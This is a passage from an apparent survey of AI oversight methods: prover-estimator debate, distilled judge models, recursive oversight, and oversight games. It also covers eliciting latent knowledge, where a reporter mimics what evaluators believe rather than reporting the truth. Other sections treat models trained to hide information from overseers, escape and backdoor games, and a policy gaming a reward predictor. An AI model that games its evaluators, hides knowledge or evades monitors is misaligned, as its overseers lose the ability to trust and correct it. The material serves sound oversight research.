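Brown-Cohen and colleagues get round this with prover-estimator debate, in which Alice, the prover, makes the argument and Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small initial reward that is larger, on average, when Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
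3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. The protocol draws a set of answers from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim.
4. Alice gains, and Bob loses, if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

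Let $\hat{p}$ be Bob's earlier probability that the claim is true. Let $z$ be 1 if the drawn answers support the claim and 0 if they do not, and let $a$ be $+1$ if Alice said "too low", $-1$ if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. Alice's reward for the round is proportional to

$$a\,(z - \hat{p})$$

Now suppose Alice divides a false claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false, consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. Alice picks a subclaim at random and says his 75% is too low. If a human then judges it, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, so on average she gains nothing.

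If Alice's argument is correct but Bob gives her claim a low probability, he has two options. He can give the subclaims high probabilities, which contradicts his earlier estimate and immediately earns her a reward. Or he can give some subclaim a low probability, and she can follow it down to the human judgment, which will prove him wrong. The rewards grow each round, so her eventual gain outweighs her earlier losses.

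### What the protocol assumes

An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument. The argument must also be stable, meaning small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is fairly small.

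Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. If a random ten of those 40 turn out to be wrong, there is no longer a majority. Each had a one-in-four chance of being among the ten, so $\rho$ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, one wrong step is enough to make the proof fail. If that step is picked at random, each has a 1% chance of being the wrong one, so $\rho$ is 100. Bob can then give every step a 99% chance of being right and still insist that the proof fails. Alice can gain only 0.01 by disputing any one step, so the protocol may reject a correct proof. Stability matters only for getting correct arguments accepted, and the protection against false ones does not depend on it.

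That protection applies to average rewards, so single verdicts can still be wrong. The bound on the computation Bob needs grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of a 2025 preprint by changing the definition of stability. They leave experiments with language models to future work.

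### Measured gains and untested arguments

Two parts of an exchange have improved verdicts in experiments: evidence that the judge could not otherwise see, and a single critique from a model better than the judge at spotting errors. Developers can keep both without running a debate by giving the predictor the relevant passages and one critique along with the output. However, the gains from critiques were measured with prompted judges, and a predictor trained on verdicts might already have learned some of what a critic would point out.

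Replies and judges' questions have shown no benefit in debates, while cross-examination and prover-estimator debate rest on theoretical arguments. None of this work covers a case like the refund review. Its author had no opponent, and the decisive question led the reviewer to a file that nobody had yet opened for the review. In the debate experiments, the debaters had all the relevant material from the start, so no question could lead anyone to look up a new fact.

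## Can a long deliberation be trained into one fast judge?

When several evaluators discuss an answer without looking anything up, a single model given the same material could in principle find the same reasons. JudgePanel, which Qian and colleagues distilled from a panel of larger models, is a direct test of how much a small judge can learn from such a discussion.

### Learning from the panel's transcripts

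The panel consists of three models and a final judge, and follows a procedure from *CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each model gives a confidence rating with its verdict. In one case, a user asked how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five shirts take four hours. Both chatbots answered 16 hours. One evaluator preferred the answer with the clearer explanation, and another thought both were equally good. The third pointed out that the shirts dry at the same time, so the right answer is four hours. The final judge agreed and declared a tie. Two of the three evaluators missed the error at first, even though finding it required no new facts.

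Qian and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B in several ways and tested each version on two collections of paired answers with known correct choices. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors and isn't swayed by an attractive style. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
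| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 86.2 | 72.3 |
| Trained on correct labels only | 87.8 | 76.3 |
| Trained on one model's reasoning | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Trained on independent votes without discussion | 88.5 | 78.6 |
| Trained on panel transcripts | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| Trained on panel transcripts, then by reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| The full panel | 94.5 | Not reported |

The untrained model was 8.3 points behind the panel on RewardBench, and the fully trained judge closed 5.1 points of that gap. The transcripts helped more on RM-Bench, where they added 11.5 points to the untrained model's score, compared with 4.0 from labels alone. The discussion seems to matter on RM-Bench, since records of evaluators voting independently added only 6.3 points. The survey by You et al. similarly counts a panel as an investigating process only if its members use one another's findings or check different things,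 so repeated scoring followed by a vote is not enough.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote eight panel discussions for each case and earned several rewards at once. A correct verdict earned 1 point, and a wrong one earned up to 0.7 if some of the imagined evaluators had been right. Another reward subtracted 0.3 when the discussion turned a correct majority into a wrong verdict. With fixed weights on these rewards, the stage added only 0.2 points on RewardBench and 1.2 on RM-Bench. The rest of the stage's gain came from an algorithm that kept shifting weight towards the rewards on which the model was furthest below its target.

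The resulting judge still writes out a whole discussion among imagined evaluators before each verdict, and Qian and colleagues tried to check whether this helps. When an imagined evaluator changed its vote, the final verdict was right 91.0% of the time on RewardBench and 85.7% on RM-Bench, which they compare with about 50% for random changes. But the judge was right about as often overall, so these figures do not show that changing votes helped, although the cases that prompted a change may have been harder than average.

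### Correct labels in place of the panel's verdicts

These scores do not measure how well a small model predicts the panel's verdicts. Qian and colleagues kept only the transcripts that ended in the human choice, so the judge never trained on the cases where the panel disagreed with the human label, which were more than half of the total. The benchmarks also score the judge against correct answers rather than the panel's verdicts. A predictor of those verdicts would have to match the panel on the discarded cases too.

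Developers most need long oversight processes when nobody has correct labels, and without those labels they could not filter the transcripts in this way. They would have to train on all the transcripts, including those in which the evaluators talked one another into a mistake. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit would remain if they did.

The filter also keeps transcripts that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. Qian and colleagues print one as an example of successful deliberation. Two programs, A and B, are meant to find the fewest steps that bring a number to zero, where each step subtracts a power of two plus a fixed number. B is correct, but A lacks a check. For example, when the starting number is 9 and the fixed number is 4, A returns two steps, although two steps subtract at least 10. One evaluator preferred A because it was simpler. Another objected that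 A mishandles negative numbers, and the first changed its vote. The objection was wrong, because A tests for negative numbers beforehand. The evaluator that raised it had called the check that A does lack "technically redundant". All three evaluators finally chose B with the highest possible confidence.

The panel had no tools, so it could not run A on the numbers 9 and 4, which would have settled the question. Its models read the same request and answers as the small judge, so JudgePanel tests only derivable evidence. The larger models may also know things that the small judge does not, and 8,500 transcripts cannot teach it all of them. Some of the remaining 3.2-point gap on RewardBench may therefore come from missing knowledge rather than missing reasoning.

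A panel's discussion is also not always worth copying. In *CollabEval*, a panel of 2024 models rated news summaries from 1 to 5. Its relevance ratings matched those of human experts 49.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the best single model. Its ratings for consistency with the source article matched 48.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% for Mistral Large working alone.

### Judges that learn to reason without a panel

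A judge can learn to deliberate without being trained on transcripts of deliberation. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict. The judge writes out its reasoning, picks one of two answers and gets 1 point if it is right. The researchers built 22,000 pairs in which they could assume one answer was better, for instance because a model had written the other in reply to a distorted version of the request. The judges learned to set out criteria, write their own answer for comparison and recheck their work, usually in about 500 tokens. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 73.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 69.5% to 82.7% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

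Running such a judge many times adds much less. Whitehouse and colleagues took the most common verdict from 32 runs on PPE, a large collection of human preferences and of problems with known answers. This raised the larger judge's accuracy from 69.6% to 70.4% and the smaller judge's from 59.8% to 61.3%. If errors in different runs were independent, a majority vote would raise 69.6% accuracy to about 98%, so the runs evidently share most of their errors.

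Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) got somewhat more from repeated runs in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Their 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own principles for each case, uses them to criticise the answers and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Each run can produce different principles, so adding up the scores across runs combines several points of view. A second model helps screen out runs with poor principles or criticisms. With 32 runs, accuracy on PPE rose from 62.2% to 65.2%.

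Newer results cast some doubt on whether JudgePanel needed its panel. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, Qwen3-14B, without panel transcripts, using reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts. It scored 83.6% on RM-Bench, almost exactly what Qian and colleagues got from training on transcripts. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different training data. But JudgePanel was not tested against reinforcement learning without transcripts, which this result suggests might have closed much of the gap.

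### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Rewarding only the final verdict teaches a judge less than rewarding only the final answer teaches a model that solves maths problems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EnGRICH* that a model can rarely guess the answer to a hard maths problem, whereas a judge choosing between two answers can guess correctly half the time. Training a judge this way therefore often rewards bad reasoning.

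To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues broke down people's written reasons for their preferences into separate points, such as "response A exceeds the character limit". A language model then counted how many of these points each judge had found. In one case, a user wanted product advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the answer that people preferred. o3 found three of the four human reasons, including that the other answer was too long. o3-mini found none of them and praised the preferred answer for its emojis and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters".

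Rewarding only the verdict made the judge's reasons worse. The share of human reasons that the judge found fell from 25.1% before training to 21.1% after, and the share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, the judge found 37.2% of the human reasons and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On creative writing, where different people had supplied the reasons, the improvement over the untrained model was much smaller, from 23.9% to 25.3%.

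This measure gives no credit for valid reasons that the human annotator did not mention. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking the reasons directly. Its method splits a judge's explanation into claims, then checks whether the evidence supports each claim, whether the explanation covers the important differences between the answers, and whether the verdict follows. When several sampled explanations all lead to the correct verdict, the judge is trained to prefer the best one over the worst.

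Both studies compared judges trained on verdicts alone with judges trained on verdicts and reasons. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | RM-Bench, verdicts alone | RM-Bench, with reasons | JudgeBench, verdicts alone | JudgeBench, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Sun and colleagues) | 73.5 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-14B (Wang and colleagues) | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
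| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Wang and colleagues) | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

JudgeBench consists of harder questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. Sun and colleagues count a verdict there only if the judge gives it in both orders of the answers. Their gain is 13 pairs out of 350, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues report larger gains, but their judge also learned from what people had written about each pair, which Sun and colleagues' judge never received.

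Better reasons also helped when the judge supplied rewards. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with each version of the 30-billion-parameter judge. On creative writing, the policy trained with the reason-checked judge scored 69.1% and the other scored 62.0%. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

Human reasons are expensive, but developers may need only a modest number. Li and colleagues used 12,000 pairs with human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good critique should cover and checks which of them the judge got right. If the judge covers $m$ points correctly, misses $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its critique scores

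$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

so a misstated point costs more than a missing one. The second model then supervised the judge on 48,000 further pairs that had only verdicts. The resulting judges beat those trained on verdicts alone on all seven benchmarks. Developers run the second model only during training, so its checks add nothing to the cost of each later verdict.

### A second checker for mathematical proofs

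Mathematical proofs are a good test of whether a judge can find derivable evidence. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical language.

1. DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs, and one of its earlier models wrote proofs for them.
2. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.
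3. The checker learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then give a score.
4. Mathematicians rated the checker's written analyses, and a second checker learned to predict these ratings. It had to decide whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the score.
5. The first checker trained again, this time with the second checker's rating as part of its reward.

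If the mathematicians gave a proof the score $s$ and the checker gave it $s'$, the reward in the last step was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second checker's rating.

Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a simple case. In step 3, a checker that gave it 0.5 but cited a division by zero that never occurs would still have earned the full reward. In step 5, it earns nothing if the second checker rates its analysis 0. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the scores were no more accurate than before. The second checker supplied both these ratings and the reward, so some of the rise may come from training the first checker to write analyses that the second rates highly,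 even if they are no better.

Shao and colleagues then used both checkers to label new proofs. They ran the first checker several times on each proof and had the second review every analysis that reported a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed this review, they gave the proof that score. If no run found a real fault, they gave it 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. This trains a long deliberation into one judge, since the checker learns from faults that a single run may have missed.

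Repeated runs can help more here than in a vote between two answers, because only one run has to find the fault. If each run independently has a 10% chance of noticing a subtle error, at least one of 64 runs will notice it 99.9% of the time. A majority vote over the same runs would almost always pass the flawed proof. But treating a single objection as decisive works only if the second checker rejects invented objections.

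DeepSeek still ran its system many times on each problem after training. On the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians who graded its proofs found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

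### Flaws that a model can detect but not describe

A model may also recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI looked for this in models they trained to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe a flaw in words. One critique was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

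Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model detects flaws with how well it describes them. They had the model write two answers to the same question and then chose between them. For detection, they kept the answer that the model considered less likely to have a flaw. For description, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and they kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If detection picks better answers, the model's yes-or-no judgment must contain information that its critiques leave out.

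Detection did better on the summaries and 3-SAT logic puzzles, while description did better on six-digit addition and a reading-comprehension test. On the summaries, detection's advantage was about the same for small and large models, even though a person checked the critiques, which should have favoured description.

A trained predictor can use signs of a flaw that it cannot express, whereas a discussion can use only the flaws that somebody puts into words. On some tasks, the predictor may therefore use information that the discussion would not bring out. But some of that information may have little to do with the answer's content. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a labeller's writing style and predict flaws because that person's summaries tend to have them. This would make its predictions more accurate on average without identifying any actual mistake.

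Later experiments on judges' reasons suggest that training can widen or narrow this gap. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only verdicts, the judge agreed more with people's choices but gave fewer of their reasons. Shao and colleagues improved the rated quality of their checker's reasons without changing the accuracy of its scores, perhaps because it could already tell how good a proof was and only had to learn to name the real faults. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons, however, the verdicts also became more accurate. Having to give specific reasons may have led the judge to notice errors it would otherwise have missed. Unlike Saunders and colleagues, neither group compared detection with description on the same pairs of answers, so their experiments do not show how large the gap is in current models.

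## What happens when predicted verdicts are used to train the next overseer?

A judge distilled from one deliberation, such as JudgePanel, could help people evaluate a stronger system, which could then help them evaluate an even stronger one. In this process, called recursive oversight, each stage relies on models from the stage before. It might extend human judgment to work that nobody can evaluate directly. But one predictor's mistakes can enter the next one's training data, and a person who examines only the last stage may be unable to see them.

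### Iterated amplification, step by step

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a chain that repeats a single round involving a person $H$ and a model $X$.

1. The person takes a hard question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of $X$ answers. The person asks more subquestions, then combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
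3. The developers train $X$ to give that combined answer directly, without any subquestions.
4. The person returns to step 1 with the improved $X$ as a helper.

Step 3, the distillation step, replaces a process with a predictor, $X$. Anyone who doubts an answer can then no longer inspect the subquestions, because $X$ gives only the answer, which it may have reached in a completely different way. Every later round relies on $X$ to predict what the person and the earlier copies would have concluded.

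At first $X$ answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once $X$ has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. To save the person's time, the developers also train a second predictor, $H'$, to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. $H'$ then generates the examples that $X$ learns from without a person's involvement. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person, helped by the model, also examines the model whenever it changes.

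The 2018 experiments used five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up when the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. A short program, standing in for a person, split each question into simpler ones. For example, it split a question about 20 repetitions into two: where the item is after 10, and where an item starting from that position ends up after 10 more. The program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 of these splits per task, whereas a model trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification took modestly more training steps than direct training and about twice as much computation per question.

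The chain therefore worked without anyone supplying correct answers to the hard questions, but it had help that a realistic chain might lack. Correct answers to basic questions, such as whether two points in a network were directly connected, came from the task itself rather than from $X$. Some decompositions also included checks. For example, to find the shortest route through a network, the program got the first point on the route from $X$, then checked that this point was next to the start. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up realistic questions.

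### Summarising books that the judges have not read

OpenAI tried a related method with human judges and real text. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, over 50 times as long as they took to do one of the smaller tasks that replaced it.

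A program cut each book into about 200 pieces, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained, usually after three rounds. The data for RLHF came from labellers, who wrote example summaries and picked the better of two attempts. The researchers did not distil the procedure into one model that goes straight from book to summary, so each book still had to be split.

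Labellers compared each summary only with the model's input. Above the lowest level, that input consisted of other summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level would see the proposal in the input and could judge a summary accurate even though it repeated the error.

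Wu and colleagues tested the models on 40 popular books published in 2020, after the models' training data ended. Two people read each book and rated summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of summaries from the best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, though, they were much worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one step to the next.

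Training on the higher levels did not solve this. A model trained only on the opening section of each book and its first combined summary did about as well as one trained at every level. Labellers also agreed with one another less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the model's mistakes made the human verdicts less reliable too. Wu and colleagues suggest that labellers could have gone back to the original text when a summary was confusing, but the study did not try this, partly because its models could read only 2,048 tokens at once, far fewer than current models can.

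### Assistants that help with evaluation

Recursive reward modelling has the same layered structure, but the earlier model helps judge the work instead of answering part of the question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so the user first trains assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could judge how well the assistants do these tasks. The user then judges the novels with the assistants' help, and a reward model learns to predict these assisted verdicts.

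In the refund review, an assistant might search the shop's records for orders likely to make a patch crash. If training on earlier verdicts had led the assistant to ignore old orders, the reviewer would accept some faulty patches, and the next reward model would learn to predict those acceptances.

The proposal assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. It also requires the assistants to assess everything that matters, because a policy trained on the verdicts may behave arbitrarily on any aspect they miss. One suggested safeguard is to have one agent divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions. The paper reports no experiments with the recursive scheme and leaves open whether mistakes grow or shrink from one agent to the next.

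### Ten stages that are each right 95% of the time

Suppose a chain has ten stages, all of which must be right, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others. The chance that the whole chain is right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To bring this up to 95%, each stage would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

The result is worse if early mistakes make later ones more likely, as the labellers' disagreements suggest they can. If the error rate rises by one percentage point per stage, from 5% to 14%, the chance of ten correct stages falls to 37%.

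The result is better if later stages fix earlier mistakes. Suppose each stage has a 5% chance of spoiling a correct result and a 50% chance of fixing a wrong one. As stages are added, the share of correct results then settles at about 91%.

Errors that every stage misses weaken this protection. Suppose that no stage can detect one in five new errors. The chain is then right about 84% of the time after ten stages and 58% after fifty, because later stages repair the detectable errors while the undetectable ones accumulate. Without any repair, shared errors would help in one respect, because if all ten stages fail on the same 5% of cases, the chain is right on the other 95%. Shared errors are harmful when developers rely on one stage to correct another.

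Today's language models share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten prompted judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges, with $n$ judges and an average correlation $\rho$, gives

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

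The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies, so a newer and better model is not necessarily more independent.

Another comparison, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), looked at whether stronger judges would correct a cheaper one called Jev. In 82 of the 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three stronger language models repeated its wrong answer. Some of the reference labels in these cases may be mistaken, since Jev and the stronger models' median verdict both disagree with them. But if most of the labels are correct, adding a stronger judge at the next stage would have fixed almost none of these errors.

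### Does a bias grow from one generation to the next?

These studies tested judges side by side, so they do not show how errors change when one judge trains the next. DeepSeek's proof checker is a short example of such a chain, since it finished its training on labels from its own checks. But those labels came from many runs and a second checker, which a simple chain of predictors would not have.

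Longer chains have been studied in models trained on their predecessors' outputs, though these models are not judges. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that a trait of the first model usually stayed the same or faded over the generations. When plain imitation did strengthen the trait, changing the random seed generally removed the effect. Models whose trait grew stronger also tended to collapse into repetitive fragments or strings of emoji, which developers would easily notice.

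Repeated training on preferences was more dangerous. When the feedback in each cycle rewards a trait, each cycle strengthens it, whereas imitation only copies what is already there. This suggests that recursive reward modelling may be more prone to growing biases than amplification by imitation. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used as judges tend to favour their own outputs, and that this preference grows when a model trains on its own judgments.

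### How far can a weaker overseer reach?

Even a chain without inherited biases has to cope with the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much this matters using four games between language models. One side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to stop it. Each model has an Elo rating in each role, and the overseer's chance of winning is

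$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ is the overseer's rating in the game and $E_H$ is its opponent's. The researchers also took each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, as a rough measure of general ability. They fitted lines that relate general ability to skill in each role.

They then analyzed a chain of such games. A trusted overseer faces a slightly stronger model, and if the overseer wins, that model becomes trusted and oversees the next one. Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer but require more games, which adds chances to fail. For example, suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent.

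| Steps | Opponent's lead in each game | Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here. If the overseer had no advantage in the game, a single step would be best, and it would succeed only 1% of the time.

The next table gives the estimated success rates in the actual games, using the best number of steps, when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer. In chess, a player with that lead is expected to score about 91%.

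| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player secretly working against them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side without seeing the source text | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

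The rates generally fall further as the gap grows. Debate levels off at about 50%, which a judge could achieve by guessing, so 51.7% is a poor result despite being the highest in the table.

These estimates depend heavily on the fitted lines, which the calculation extends without a ceiling. In the Backdoor Code games that the models played, even the strongest attackers did not clearly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest inspectors. Better attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Engels and colleagues also prompted the models to play their roles and ran only single games, so no winner trained the next overseer. The calculation multiplies the chances at each step as if the steps were independent. The results are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how often a real chain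 would fail.

### Answers that match what the evaluator would believe

A chain can also fail even when every verdict used in training is correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after any series of actions, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. The predicted video could look perfect for a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and fakes the camera feed.

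To predict the doctored video, the system must in some sense represent the doctoring. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it only on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly where people are unsure.

Two different reporters fit that training data. A direct translator converts the system's internal information into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

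| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: burglar fails in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: burglar succeeds in plain view | No | No | No |
| Later use: theft hidden by a doctored feed | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters make the same predictions on every training case, so they have the same loss and the data don't favour the translator. If some labels were mistaken, the simulator would have the lower loss because it would reproduce them. The best model of slow judgments on Fermi questions presumably gained some of its accuracy by reproducing mistaken judgments.

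A predictor of oversight verdicts is trained to match the evaluator's conclusions, so it is supposed to simulate the evaluator. This becomes a problem when the next stage treats its prediction as a fact about the world. In iterated amplification, for instance, the person needs to know whether a subanswer is true, but the predictor $X$ has learned only to give the answer the previous process would have produced.

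### Can better training separate the two?

One reply is to strengthen the oversight process, so that people can label harder cases with help from amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling. But the simulator can then simulate the assisted person, whose answers are also correct throughout the training data. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that the system may still have information this person lacks, because ordinary training may need fewer resources to acquire knowledge than any process that explains it to people. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Better oversight would leave fewer cases where the two reporters differ, but developers with a limited budget could not be sure of eliminating them all.

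Another reply is to penalise the simulator for its complexity or its computation time. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a translator might need only a kind of dictionary, so developers could favour the simpler reporter. But if the system's internal model is far more detailed than a person's, the translator could be the more complicated of the two. The ARC researchers consider penalising computation time more promising, since a translator can reuse work that the system has already done. That penalty could still fail if simulating a person takes little computation in the training cases.

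One proposal submitted for the Alignment Research Center's ELK prize was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. The center's *ELK prize results* objects that a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers a person would find plausible.

These objections are deliberately demanding, because the ARC researchers reject a method once they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however rare. In practice, answering from internal information may be the easiest thing for networks to learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites some encouraging evidence that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers have found, without using any labels, patterns in models' internal activity that track truth. Neither result shows which kind of reporter would result from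 training in cases where the evaluator is wrong.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a version of the worst-case argument. In their example, developers train an AI weather reporter on measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. They can grade its answers about those measurements, but not about sunshine, which nobody recorded. When asked about sunshine, the trained system might give its best estimate or the answer its evaluators would mark as true. The theorem is that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest answer, even if all the feedback is correct.

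The theorem means that developers cannot guarantee honesty just by making the verdicts in the training data more accurate. It does not show that dishonest answers are likely, or rule out methods that choose between equally capable systems based on what happens inside them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes varying the oversight instead. During training, the model is told how thorough each evaluation is, and at deployment it is asked for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will extrapolate the trend from weak to strong oversight. But the strongest evaluator in the training data is still a real one, so a model that repeats that evaluator's beliefs would fit the data equally well.

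Researchers can test such methods only on models that do not readily reveal information their overseers lack. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built models that deliberately answer badly when the overseer seems not to know the answer and correctly otherwise. Their strongest model resisted attempts to extract hidden information much better than earlier test models and kept its advantage over the overseer. Because the researchers trained these models to hide information, a method that works on them could still fail on a human simulator that emerges from ordinary training.

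## What happens when a system is trained to score well with the predictor?

Developers measure a predictor's accuracy on a particular set of outputs. When a policy is trained against the predictor, the policy's outputs shift toward whatever the predictor scores highly, so the measured accuracy may no longer apply.

In the example of the 1,000 patches, the predictor gives the 600 clean ones a score of 0.98 and the 400 untidy ones 0.78. The average score, 0.90, matches the share of patches that are good. Suppose the policy that writes the patches is then trained on these scores, and it learns to make every patch look clean without fixing any faults. The predicted pass rate rises from 0.90 to 0.98, while the real rate stays at 0.90. The predictor's average squared error rises from 0.0804 to 0.0964, which is worse than the 0.09 from giving every patch a score of 0.90. The threshold of 0.8, which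 used to catch 88 of the 100 faulty patches, now catches none.

The predictor was right about the earlier patches. Clean ones passed more often, perhaps because careful authors both tidy their code and test it. Training breaks this connection because the policy can tidy a patch without testing it. More verdicts on the earlier patches would not have revealed the problem, since tidiness and care still went together there.

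### How a rare error becomes the usual output

Training can also lower the real pass rate. Suppose one patch in 10,000 deletes the refund calculation and returns a fixed amount. These patches are short and tidy, so the predictor gives them a score of 1, although all of them are faulty. They add only 0.0001 to the average squared error on past patches. But a policy trained for long enough may learn to write only patches of this kind, because they always get the highest score. The predicted pass rate is then 1 and the real rate is 0. The policy's regret, meaning the gap between its real performance and the best possible, is as large as it can be, even though the predictor's error on past patches was tiny.

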